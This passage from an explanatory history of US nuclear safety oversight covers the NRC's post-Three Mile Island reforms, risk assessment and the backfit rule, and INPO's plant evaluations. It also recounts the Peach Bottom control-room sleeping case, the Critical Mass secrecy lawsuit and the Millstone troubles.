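The reforms based on agency practice turned out to be the easiest to drop. The NRC closed Michelson's old office in 1999 and replaced the grades with the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, and it did not need Congress for either. The agency has also dropped license conditions. Around 2000 it began letting plants remove the systems for sampling reactor water after an accident, one of the items in the Maine Yankee order. The number of resident inspectors and their hours also depend on agency practice, which matters for the cuts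 the NRC has been making since 2025.

### Estimating the chance of a melted core

Before the accident, NRC engineers decided which accidents were "credible" and required several layers of protection against them, an approach they called defense in depth. It partly worked at Three Mile Island, where the containment building kept in nearly all of the dangerous radioactive material. But it gave the agency no good way to decide which of 369 fixes to do first, or whether another backup pump was worth the money.

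Probabilistic risk assessment addresses such questions by estimating how often each chain of failures will occur. Its basic tool is the event tree, which starts with one fault and branches wherever the next step can either work or fail. Here is a small one, with invented numbers, for the kind of leak that destroyed the Three Mile Island reactor.

Suppose the feedwater fails twice a year, and the relief valve opens and sticks in 1 of every 100 failures. When the valve sticks, the crew fails to close the backup valve soon enough in 1 of every 10 cases. In 1 of every 10 of those cases, the crew also cuts back the emergency pumps.

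| What follows the loss of feedwater | Calculation | Times per year | Core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relief valve closes | 2 × 0.99 | 1.98 | Safe |
| Valve sticks, crew closes the backup valve | 2 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.018 | Safe |
| Valve sticks, leak continues, pumps keep running | 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0018 | Safe |
| Valve sticks, leak continues, crew cuts back the pumps | 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0002 | Melts |

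The second row is roughly what happened at Davis-Besse in 1977, and the last row is what happened at Three Mile Island. A single reactor would melt this way once in 5,000 years, so a fleet of 70 would have one such meltdown about every 70 years.

The NRC's reviewers had worried most about a large pipe breaking. If that happens once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, the core melts once in a million years, which makes the small leak 200 times more likely to melt it. Strengthening the large pipe would therefore hardly change the total risk, while a better valve indicator that cut the crew's failures from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would reduce the small-leak risk tenfold.

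The tree's weak point is its assumption that the two human errors are independent. A crew that does not realize the reactor is leaking water is also likely to think it has too much water. If such a crew cuts back the pumps 8 times in 10 instead of 1 in 10, the core melts once in 625 years, and the fleet loses a reactor about every nine years. Nobody in 1979 had good data on probabilities like these.

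The Reactor Safety Study had already used these methods in 1975 and identified small leaks and human error as risks. Critics objected that it missed many paths to an accident and that its data did not support the reassuring comparisons in its summary. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of that summary. Two months later, the Three Mile Island accident followed the sort of path the study had identified, which made its detailed findings more credible than its summary.

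The NRC was still slow to adopt risk assessment. The GAO advised in 1985 that the method was too uncertain for more than limited uses, such as setting priorities and weighing the benefits of proposed rules. In 1986 the commissioners adopted safety goals under which accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' existing risk of accidental death, and its operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. In 1988 the agency asked every operator to look for its plant's weak points, and in 1991 it completed a detailed study of five plants. The goals were policy and the 1988 request was a letter, so neither had the force of a rule. In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement encouraging wider use of risk assessment, but it mostly used the method to find requirements that were stricter than necessary.

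In 1985, a commissioner noted that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO). With around 100 reactors, that works out to one severe accident in roughly 2,900 reactor-years. Walker and Wellock say the agency's estimates for melted cores could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If so, the twenty-year chance could have been anything from about 7% to a near certainty.

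### What the reforms cost, and the backfit rule

The new requirements were expensive, but it is hard to say how expensive because reactor costs were already rising before 1979. Lee's figure of 13,000 man-years for one draft plan, or about 190 for each of 70 reactors, gives a rough sense of the scale, though the NRC's final requirements differed from that draft.

Seabrook is the usual example of how slow and expensive building a nuclear plant became. Its owners applied for a construction permit in 1973, got an operating license in 1990 and spent over $6 billion on 1,150 megawatts. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which took four years from application to license, had cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts in 1960. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or around five times as much after allowing for inflation. The Three Mile Island accident explains only part of the increase.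 Seabrook had faced protests and legal challenges from the beginning, and delays added to the cost because interest kept accumulating. The NRC responded to the long fights over Seabrook and Shoreham by offering future applicants a single license for both construction and operation.

The industry wanted protection from backfits, which are new requirements that the NRC imposes on reactors it has already licensed. In 1981 the agency created a committee of senior managers to screen new demands on all plants. In 1985 it adopted a strict backfit rule that required the staff to show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the increase justified the cost.

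In a hypothetical case of the test, a fix costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a major accident by 1 in 10,000 a year for the plant's remaining 30 years. An accident would expose the public to a million person-rem (one person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person), so the fix would avoid 3,000 person-rem on average. At $1,000 per person-rem, a figure the NRC used in the 1980s, that is worth $3 million, less than the fix's cost, so the fix fails. If it cuts the chance by 2 in 10,000 a year, the benefit is worth $6 million and the fix passes. Because the estimates could be off by a factor of ten, a determined analyst on either side could often get the answer they wanted.

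Commissioner James Asselstine dissented, writing in a passage quoted by POGO that he had never seen a regulator "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities." The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court threw out the rule because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what basic safety required. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988, making clear that cost would not count when a plant was breaking an existing rule or when a change was necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The court upheld that version in 1989.

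This rule is sensible in many ways, since engineers who spend the year on a trivial change are not spending it on a serious one. But the NRC has to justify adding a requirement to an existing plant, and it does not have to pass the same test to remove one.

### The issues that stayed open

Critics thought the NRC had become too lenient well before it finished its reforms. When POGO reviewed the agency's records in 1996, it found that operators had not yet made 76 high-priority safety improvements at a total of at least 62 plants. The NRC had decided on some of these improvements as early as 1978. Operators said they had made another 389, but the agency had not checked them. Some high-priority issues had been open for nearly twenty years.

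POGO also complained about how the NRC used the word "resolved". The NRC called an issue resolved once it had issued a requirement or guidance, or had formally decided that no change was needed. An issue could therefore count as resolved without any plant having fixed it. Of 62 high-priority issues since 1984, the agency had closed 33 with no new requirement.

In its defense, the NRC said it had nearly finished the accident reforms. In *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Plants* (1993), a report to Congress three years before POGO's, acting NRC chairman Kenneth Rogers said 82 plants had completed all their Action Plan requirements. The number of unfinished items had fallen from 86 to 61 in a year. Of those 61, 34 belonged to two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama that had been shut since 1985, and the other 27 were spread across 25 plants. The agency also held that operators, not inspectors,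 are responsible for safety, and its chair in 1996, Shirley Ann Jackson, described it as essentially an auditing agency.

The two sets of numbers are compatible, because POGO counted other safety issues as well as those from the Action Plan. The NRC has the better case on the Action Plan. Fourteen years is slow, but one unfinished item at each of 25 plants does not make the reform a failure. Some of POGO's evidence is also weaker than it sounds. When the NRC closed an issue without a new requirement, it may have given in, or it may have studied the problem and found little risk, and a reader cannot tell which from a count of 33. POGO says that the Vogtle plant in Georgia came "within hours of a meltdown" in 1990 when its backup generators failed, but the crew restored power in 36 minutes.

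POGO was right about the emergency sumps, though. After a leak, pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building and send it back to the core. Loose debris can clog the sump's screens. The NRC declared this issue resolved in 1985, but POGO counted four recurrences by 1996. The agency reopened the question for pressurized water reactors that year and was still working on it well into the 2010s.

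## How the institute came to enforce its standards, 1980 to 1990

The institute had none of the NRC's legal powers to fine an operator, order a repair or close a plant. When some members challenged it early on, senior executives reviewed the problem and gave the institute more authority, according to slides Wallace presented at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In January 1988 the institute's president told the board of Philadelphia Electric that conduct at its Peach Bottom plant had embarrassed the industry and the nation, and that nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. The company's president resigned within a month.

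The institute could speak to a board this way because it knew in detail how each company ran its reactors. Most of that knowledge came from plant evaluations.

### A plant evaluation from start to finish

The institute describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the United States submits under an international treaty. For the 1980s, there is an unusually full record of the same work at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The institute's evaluations are confidential, but Philadelphia Electric later sent the NRC a thick file of the institute's letters and field notes, with a covering letter from the utility's president, John Austin (1988).

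Before a visit, the team studies the plant's operating data and event reports to decide where to look. Some evaluators go early to watch a refueling outage or another busy period. A full team has 18 to 25 people, some from the institute and the rest peers who do similar jobs at other operators. They compare the plant with written performance objectives, which the industry helps to draft and which often go beyond NRC requirements.

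Mary Jo Rogers, a consultant who used to run management development at the operator Exelon Nuclear, writes in Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* that the team spends two weeks on site. The team reviews data, but it also spends a lot of time watching people work, and it tests control room crews with emergencies on a simulator.

At Peach Bottom in December 1985, for example, evaluators watched one crew hand over to the next. The plant's procedures required control room supervisors to check the control panels and read the reactor log within the first hour, but four of the five did neither. One supervisor thought a pump was out of service when it was running. Another member of the crew phoned his replacement and told him to come and meet him in person because of the visitors. He then told the evaluator that they normally did the handover in the locker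 room, and that their supervisors knew. People behave better when evaluators are around, which limits what any announced visit can find.

Evaluators number each fact in their notes and cite those numbers in their conclusions. The team combines the conclusions into written findings, now called areas for improvement, each with a recommendation. It also marks problems found before. At Peach Bottom, 23 of the findings in October 1986 repeated or continued earlier ones, compared with 25 in 1985 and 26 in 1984.

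The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. Afterward, its leaders may add impressions that they cannot document well enough to put in the report. In January 1985, team leaders told Philadelphia Electric's executives that Peach Bottom's managers were afraid to enforce high standards because they expected head office to overrule them. This warning was probably more useful to a chief executive than another minor finding, such as a faulty label on a valve.

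The institute also rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It was already giving 5s in 1986, when it called that category "marginal", though some outside descriptions give a scale of 1 to 4. The company states in writing what it will do about each finding, and the next team checks whether it did. In the 1980s, when a plant had a low rating, the institute sent a small team to check progress and scheduled the plant's next evaluation early.

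### Monitoring between evaluations

Because a plant can get a lot worse in two years, the institute has monitored every plant continuously since late 2014, using data that operators send each month. Each of its monitoring leaders follows about six plants and gives the plants' managers a written summary twice a quarter. Full evaluations now alternate with smaller visits, and each plant gets one or the other about every two years. The full evaluations also count as reviews for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the institute's international counterpart.

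The institute sorts plants by how well they perform and how likely they are to keep it up. Plants in the lightest category get only routine contact. Those in the middle need a detailed improvement plan, and those in the heaviest need a recovery plan with outside help. The institute can single out a few plants in the heaviest category for "special focus". Jeff Place, who runs the institute's work with operators, said that just under 70% of plants were in the lightest category and that the goal was 90% by 2030 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Giving strong plants only routine contact frees evaluators to spend more time on weak ones, but it makes the institute more dependent on its data to notice when a strong plant is getting worse.

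Place put the institute's staff at 300, with about 60 more people on loan from the industry. The institute also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Borrowed staff are a cheap source of current expertise. The institute's budget is about $110 million a year, ten times its 1980 budget, or roughly two and a half times after adjusting for inflation.

### Passing on what went wrong

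The institute now requires operators to report events through a shared database, so that warnings don't get lost as the one from Davis-Besse did. Operators must report the most urgent events within six business days and the rest within about 30 or 90 days. The institute's analysts look for events that could happen at other plants and for patterns that staff at a single plant wouldn't notice. They then send out reports at four levels.

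| Report | What it covers | What operators have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | Significant events, a critical issue or a worsening trend | Act on the recommendations |
| Level 2 | A problem that could affect many plants, even if it has not yet caused a significant event | Act on the recommendations |
| Level 3 | An important event and its lessons | Review it, and act if it applies |
| Level 4 | A notable trend in equipment failures or human error | Review it, and act if it applies |

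Evaluators visit the plant to check whether the operator acted on the first two kinds. The 1980s version of this system had fewer levels but worked much the same way, and it could still fail, as it did at Peach Bottom.

In December 1983, Zack Pate, who became the institute's president the following year, wrote to its members about crews who had moved control rods incorrectly. These rods absorb neutrons to control a reactor's power, and serious mistakes with them can damage the fuel. Pate recommended that every crew discuss the recent cases, and the institute issued a formal report in 1984. At the Peach Bottom plant, the training coordinator put that report on the crews' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986, a crew there made the same kind of error.

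The institute had identified the pattern and sent written advice to the right plant, which is far more than anyone did after Davis-Besse. But whether the plant followed the advice still depended on one engineer not crossing it off a list. The institute's investigator did not think poor training was a major cause of the error, because the plant's newer courses covered the subject. However, none of the four people involved had taken the newer course for beginners.

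Operators can also ask for help with a specific problem. If a plant is struggling with a maintenance task, the institute sends its own staff and someone from a plant that does the task particularly well. Weak plants get priority, and the institute sometimes suggests a visit without being asked. The contacts people make this way can also be useful without the institute's involvement. Rogers describes how in 2006 Entergy's River Bend plant had to cut power and shut down several times because of problems that threatened its fuel. One of its crew called a manager at Exelon, a competitor, whom he had met on an industry committee. The manager spent a week at River Bend, with his bosses' full support.

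### Accreditation

Accreditation is the institute's approval of a plant's training programs. Teams from the institute review how the plant trains its crews, technicians and engineers, but a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, makes the final decision. Its 16 to 24 members come from the nuclear industry, universities and training departments in other industries, and the NRC nominates others. Five members sit on each case, including three who do not work for a nuclear utility.

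A plant has to renew its accreditation every six years. If the board finds serious problems, it can delay a first accreditation, put a program on probation or withdraw its approval.

Accreditation carries more legal weight than anything else the institute does. The NRC first responded to the 1982 statute on training with a policy statement that endorsed the institute's program, but in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute required binding requirements. The NRC issued a training rule in 1993 and accepts accreditation as a way to comply with it. A company that lost accreditation would have to find another way to convince the NRC that its training was adequate.

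The NRC has several reasons to accept the board's decisions in place of its own review. The board's standards cover what the training rule requires, and most of the people deciding a case do not work for the companies under review. Former NRC executives take part in the board's work. NRC staff can watch its sessions and, on request, join the teams that visit plants, and the agency checks each year that the process still serves the rule's purpose. The NRC also still licenses control room crews itself, so it might notice if the board became too lenient. Repeating all the reviews would cost a good deal and probably add little.

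### How the institute gets companies to obey

Except in accreditation, the institute has to make ignoring it unpleasant, and it starts with chief executives. At a Hoover Institution seminar, James Ellis, the institute's former head, listed direct contact with them as one of five reasons for its success. The institute holds a conference for the industry's leaders every year. In one closed session, according to Rogers, the chief executives see the industry's performers ranked from best to worst.

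A ranking keeps up the pressure however good the industry gets, because somebody always comes last. The executive at the bottom cannot easily blame ignorant outsiders, since the others in the room run the same kind of business. Secrecy also helps. In the 1980s these companies seldom competed for customers, so a bad result embarrassed an executive but did not give a rival an advantage.

A low rating also raises a company's NEIL premiums, although these were at first so small that even doubling them would not have deterred the operator in the invented example. If a chief executive does not respond, the institute can go to the company's board of directors. It can also call the company before the institute's own board, which consists mostly of other chief executives, and as a last resort it can suspend the company's membership. The institute says that, up to January 2025, every company licensed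 to operate or build a commercial reactor had remained a member without interruption, so it has apparently never suspended one. Wallace says that pressure from the institute can lead a company to shut a plant or replace its executives.

The possibility that the NRC will act strengthens the institute's enforcement. The institute does not routinely give the NRC its evaluations. If its staff find that a plant is breaking a federal rule, they tell the company, which is supposed to report the problem to the NRC. If the company does not, the institute's policy is to make sure the NRC finds out.

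### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

In December 1984, the institute's fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom found that the plant was getting worse. Managers and supervisors avoided confronting people about poor work, and used company tradition as an excuse not to change things. The institute returned early, in December 1985, and listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. It rated the plant 5, the lowest rating. Of the 44 plants it had evaluated since its previous visit, only three others had received a 5.

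Philadelphia Electric's managers came to the exit meeting in January 1986 prepared to argue. They won on four or five points, and the discussion then focused on those. A few days later Pate wrote to the chief executive, Lee Everett, that the managers were using their knowledge to "defend the status quo". He pointed out that even if a fifth of the 431 items were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more problems than most plants. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, that his managers had only been trying to help the institute improve its inspections, and that the company would not rest until Peach Bottom was among the best.

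A small team came back in April and found some improvement. It also saw a shift technical advisor, the engineer who was supposed to keep a clear head in an emergency, sneak up behind a man controlling a running reactor and kick him behind the knee. Another time, the advisor threw a pad of paper at the person at the controls. The supervisors who watched this did not correct him.

The NRC was also losing patience. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by four licensed crew members, and in its published assessment of the plant it criticized complacency and defensive managers. That November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern. The institute evaluated the plant again that autumn and found enough progress to raise its rating to 4.

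In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the crews and make them more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, but this had no effect, and they eventually went to the NRC. The agency's regional office heard on 24 March 1987 that people had been sleeping in the control room, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). On 31 March the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. The other was already down for refueling.

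The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that day that the sleeping had been going on for at least five months. If so, it had begun by about the time the institute raised the plant's rating. The institute's evaluators had correctly described the plant's supervisors as lax, but they had missed the worst result, the sleeping. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant but still needed a tip to discover it. Many of the problems happened on the overnight shift, and only people who worked beside the crews reported them.

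### The letter to the board

After the shutdown, Everett asked the institute for help, and it assembled a panel of one of its own staff and four managers from other operators. The panel soon concluded that the company's executives did not accept their share of the blame. In September, the company's second-in-command told Pate that an outside consultant had found the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated at head office, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. A few days later the company told the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting that the trouble lay mainly at the plant, but the commissioners did not accept this.

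The institute evaluated Peach Bottom again that month and gave it another 5. In October, when a team presented its findings on the head office, Everett asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

In December Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company resisted, then allowed one institute manager to read the file at its offices. The file was a stack of interview material about seven inches thick, with no written summary or conclusions. Interviewees described video games, rubber band fights, a time when only one person was in the control room with the reactors at power, and another time when everyone there was asleep. This was considerably worse than what the company had told the institute or the panel.

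On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote a twelve-page letter to Robert Harrison, who chaired a special committee of the company's board, and enclosed copies for every director. He called the crews' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but put overall responsibility on head office. The company had removed crew members and the plant manager from their jobs, but did not seem to have held any corporate executive accountable. Pate doubted that moving the same managers into new positions would change much. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman and senior staff.

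Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January. He wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues", but also said that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned as president on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), part of which is dated 12 February, still lists Everett as chairman and chief executive. By the time the company briefed the NRC on its readiness to restart, Joseph Paquette had both jobs.

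Later that year the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest until then. It also decided to fine 33 current and former crew members $500 to $1,000 each, the first time it had fined individuals in such jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commissioners allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the company's share of the fine.

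Pate wrote in his own letter that General Electric engineers gave the NRC the damning information that closed the plant, although some accounts credit the institute. The institute did make sure that the NRC saw a harsh account of the company's executives, by asking the company to deliver it more than nine months after the shutdown.

### Peer pressure or the NRC

Rees attributes the institute's influence partly to what he calls industrial morality, a shared idea of how a responsible nuclear company behaves. Executives use it to judge each other and, in time, themselves. In *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), Neil Gunningham and Rees argue that economists have largely overlooked this kind of control because they focus on individuals and pay too little attention to groups. They add that industrial morality depends partly on outside pressure and the state to work.

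On this account, the institute's standards define what an executive should be ashamed of, and the annual conference puts him in front of his peers. Most executives will then fix their plants without being threatened. The NRC is needed for the executive who does not care what his peers think. They have more reason to press him because a scandal at his plant could bring new rules for everyone.

A simpler explanation is that the NRC did the enforcing and the institute mostly gave advice. Peach Bottom supports this fairly well. For more than two years, the institute appealed to Philadelphia Electric's professional pride through two bad ratings and several personal letters from Pate. The company responded with improvement plans that did not work, and it changed its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant. The institute's evaluators had seen part of the problem in January 1986, when they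 noticed that the company's memos made high standards sound like demands from outsiders.

But most of the NRC's efforts failed at Peach Bottom too. *Enforcement History*, an internal NRC memo by Gallo, lists serious enforcement actions against the plant going back to April 1981. By the end of 1986 the agency had tried fines, a critical public assessment, a letter from its top staff official and a private meeting with its chairman. The company ignored the NRC about as thoroughly as it ignored the institute, until the agency imposed a penalty that cost over a thousand times as much as the 1986 fine. The NRC could do that to a plant where people slept at the controls, but hardly to every plant with careless handovers.

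Pate's letter probably hastened the executives' departure, which the shutdown had already made likely. Austin resigned 23 days after Pate wrote to the board and five days after he forwarded the letter to the NRC, which suggests the letter mattered. But the plant had been shut for ten months, at great expense, and the board needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. The NRC had also been objecting since September that the company was blaming its crews for failures at head office.

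The institute was not simply repeating what the NRC wanted, though. Under pressure from the agency to check the plant more independently, Philadelphia Electric had planned several new layers of outside advisers, monitors and committees. Pate thought there were far too many, and that they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. He noted that the General Electric engineers had been an outside fix of the same sort, and that the crews' resentment of them had probably made the behavior worse. (He might have added that without them the NRC would not have found out.)

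Peach Bottom is also unrepresentative of the institute's work, because it became public only after everything else had failed. If another company got a 5 and fixed its plant, the institute would have kept both the rating and the recovery confidential. The NRC's threat was clearly necessary to move a company as stubborn as Philadelphia Electric, but peer pressure better explains why ordinary companies lent the institute hundreds of their employees and met standards that no NRC rule required. Even so, the institute has never had to rely on peer pressure without the possibility of NRC action.

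## Secrecy, competition and pressure from Congress, 1990 to 2001

During the 1990s, a lawsuit nearly opened some of the institute's reports to the public, many of its members became competitors, and a senator threatened the NRC's budget. Any of these could have ended the arrangement that developed after Three Mile Island.

### The lawsuit over the institute's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for a set of the institute's reports on events at plants and their lessons, but not for its plant evaluations. The group filed its request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for records that a federal agency holds. The institute had given the NRC copies on condition that the agency not release them without the institute's permission, which the institute refused to give.

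The NRC turned the request down, citing the act's exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. The institute's reports did not fit either test well, because the NRC could order operators to hand over information and the operators hardly competed with each other.

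A trial judge twice ruled for the NRC, and panels of appeals judges twice wanted more evidence, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in August 1992. Its decision, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), kept the old test only for information that companies must give the government. If a company provides information voluntarily, the agency can keep it secret as long as the company would not normally release that kind of information to the public. The institute's reports easily qualified because it supplied them voluntarily and did not publish them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court a year later, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical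 Mass Stand* (1993).

The new rule depended on how the NRC got the reports rather than on their contents. If the agency had ordered the institute to supply them, the older and stricter test would have applied. The institute therefore had a good reason to keep cooperating if it wanted secrecy, and the NRC, which wanted the reports, had a good reason not to demand them.

The plant evaluations were protected more simply, because the NRC normally had no copies for anyone to request. Its inspectors could read the evaluations at the plant, but agency policy was not to take or copy them.

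### Whether publicity would make people less frank

The institute mainly argued that people are more honest in private. Its investigators asked plant staff to criticize themselves and their colleagues, because human error often caused the events they investigated. Officials from the institute and the NRC said under oath that staff would say less if the public could read the results. The institute also told the court that if the reports became public, it would stop sharing them with the NRC and would fight any attempt to make it continue.

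Critical Mass replied that operators already sent the NRC public reports on similar events, and that everyone agreed these were truthful as far as they went. It also argued that workers who make mistakes fear their bosses more than newspapers, and that their bosses could read the institute's reports. The institute answered that nobody was ever disciplined because of the institute's reports.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), Judge Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia admitted that no amount of testimony could settle in advance whether people would be less candid if the reports became public. He ruled for the NRC because both it and the institute believed people would be. He thought disclosure would turn the two organizations into "wary allies" who duplicated each other's work. That is a decent argument for protecting the relationship, but it doesn't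 prove the claim about candor.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) records a stronger argument the institute made for keeping plant evaluations secret. The evaluators measure plants against a standard of excellence, so even a safe plant gets a list of shortcomings. If the list were public, the company would have to defend itself to customers and investors. It might aim only to meet the legal minimum and argue with the evaluators about everything else. Philadelphia Electric's managers had argued this way even though their evaluations were secret.

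### Who checks a secret inspector

The public could not judge the institute's work, so it had to rely on the NRC to read the reports and act on them. Two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO to find out whether the NRC was using the institute as a substitute for its own inspections.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was doing so in 1991, although the NRC had done something close to it earlier. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. The next year it cut the number to between three and six a year because the institute was doing similar, more comprehensive reviews.

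GAO also found that the NRC had not published notices about some hazards because the institute had already warned the industry. The NRC normally published about 90 information notices a year, but it had dropped about 12 over two years for this reason. One would have covered a type of relief valve that workers had set wrongly at three plants. The institute had warned operators about the valve, but nothing available to the public connected the three cases. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not the institute had issued a warning. This would have taken little extra work, since NRC staff had already begun drafting some of them.

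Until August 1990, resident inspectors largely decided for themselves which of the institute's evaluations to read. The NRC changed this after a House subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed Seabrook without reviewing some of the institute's reports on the plant. Inspectors then had to read every evaluation, and their supervisors had to review them on visits.

In December 1993, Public Citizen, the Nader organization that ran Critical Mass, compared the institute's leaked evaluations of 56 plants with the NRC's public assessments. The NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the problems the institute had found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. In training and qualification, the institute had listed 35 problems and the NRC 13. Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had "abandoned tough regulation". The NRC answered that the institute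 looked at many things besides safety.

Two senators asked for explanations. The NRC contacted the institute, whose vice president, W. R. Kindley, gave the NRC written permission to paraphrase two of the leaked evaluations in its replies. One evaluation covered Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the 1977 accident. Public Citizen said the NRC had missed three of the institute's five findings there and contradicted the other two.

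NRC chairman Ivan Selin's reply on Davis-Besse suggests that most of this was minor. One of the supposedly missed findings, about poor teamwork in the control room, matched problems in the NRC's detailed inspection reports, but Public Citizen had compared the institute's evaluation only with the agency's summary. Another concerned late reports to the institute's equipment database, which the NRC did not require. The third was about radiation badges, and the worst error, in 2 of almost 200 checks, was 8% above the recommended limit. The institute had not thought any of the five findings important enough to include in its executive summary.

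But the NRC also discovered that the supervisor responsible for Davis-Besse had not read the evaluation, and it found similar lapses at other sites. The agency had required its staff to do these reviews for more than three years, and it found out that they were being skipped only because somebody leaked the reports. This supports the critics' case better than their count of missing findings does.

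No operator left the institute after 56 of its evaluations leaked. That is some evidence that operators would stay candid if evaluations were public, though one leak is a much smaller shock than routine publication. Secrecy lasted through the decade mainly because the NRC wanted to keep its access to the institute's work and the courts let the agency promise confidentiality in return.

### When the members became rivals

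Most of the institute's members had been regional monopolies, but in the late 1990s many states began restructuring their electricity industries so that power plants competed to sell electricity at market prices. Many utilities sold their reactors, often to companies such as Exelon and Entergy that were building up large fleets.

This gave operators a possible reason to keep useful methods to themselves. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour takes in $720,000 a day. If its owner works out how to refuel five days faster, it takes in an extra $3.6 million each time, and might not want competitors to learn how. But sharing the method costs the owner very little, because one more reactor running for five extra days hardly changes the price of electricity. The owner has even less reason to hide a safety problem from competitors, since an accident at one of their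 plants could still close its own.

Maintenance was a bigger worry. Shirley Ann Jackson, who chaired the NRC from 1995, warned in a speech quoted by POGO that competition might create "pressures to minimize expenditures to the point that safety is compromised." The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* also said that some companies might struggle to pay to run their plants safely and to dismantle them.

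Competition can also improve maintenance, because an owner that can no longer pass the cost of a breakdown on to its customers has more reason to prevent one. It has no such reason to maintain a backup pump that sits idle unless something goes wrong, and skipping that work saves money immediately. The NRC had adopted a rule in 1991 requiring adequate maintenance at every plant, which gave some protection against this. The industry had called the rule unnecessary, but Walker and Wellock note that the agency blamed maintenance for more than 35% of the abnormal events it had reported to Congress over a decade.

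The NRC paid for a study of deregulation in US airlines, US railroads and Britain's nuclear industry, where governments had loosened economic control but kept safety rules. Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and her colleagues drew on earlier research and interviews. Their report, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, published in 2001, concluded that an industry can stay reasonably safe after deregulation, especially where safety and productivity go together. But they found harm to safety in all three industries, caused mainly by financial pressure, mergers between companies with different habits, heavier use of contractors, and job cuts. They thought the size and speed of these changes made safety harder to manage.

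Bier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that it was too soon to know how such changes would affect American reactors. Later research, including work described by LSE (2014), found that safety did not get worse after plants changed hands.

No operator left the institute when its members became competitors. It is harder to know whether they shared less information with each other, because their reports to the institute are secret. Davis-Besse was already failing to report some equipment failures to the institute in 1993, before it faced much competition. Exelon's help to Entergy at River Bend in 2006 suggests that rivals were still willing to share expertise.

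The operators had strong reasons to stay in the institute. They still shared the industry's reputation and the cost of a major accident, and leaving would have complicated their insurance and training. Some also hoped to run their reactors for longer, which gave them more future income to lose. In 1998 the owners of Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Oconee in South Carolina became the first to ask the NRC for another 20 years of operation. Limited competition between utilities may have made the institute easier to found, but it was not necessary for the institute's survival.

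### Millstone

Millstone, a plant with three reactors on the Connecticut coast, caused the NRC more trouble in the 1990s than any other plant. Early in the decade, several employees said that its owner, Northeast Utilities, had harassed or fired them for reporting safety problems. The NRC concluded that the safety problems were minor and already fixed, but that the harassment was real, and it fined the company $100,000. It fined the company again in 1993 and 1994 for failing to follow procedures.

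The employees then objected to the way Millstone refueled its oldest reactor. NRC rules allowed the company to move a third of the fuel into the storage pool at one time, but for years it had moved all the fuel at once and called this an emergency procedure. The NRC knew about the practice and changed the license in November 1995 to allow it. In March 1996 *Time* put the whistleblowers on its cover and accused the agency of caring more about the industry's finances than about public safety.

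The NRC's task force later concluded that the refueling practice posed little danger. But investigators from the agency and the company found hundreds of other failures to follow procedures or keep the plant in order. All three reactors were shut down by then, and the NRC said none could restart without a formal vote of its commissioners. The third reactor restarted in 1998 and the second in 1999, but the oldest never ran again.

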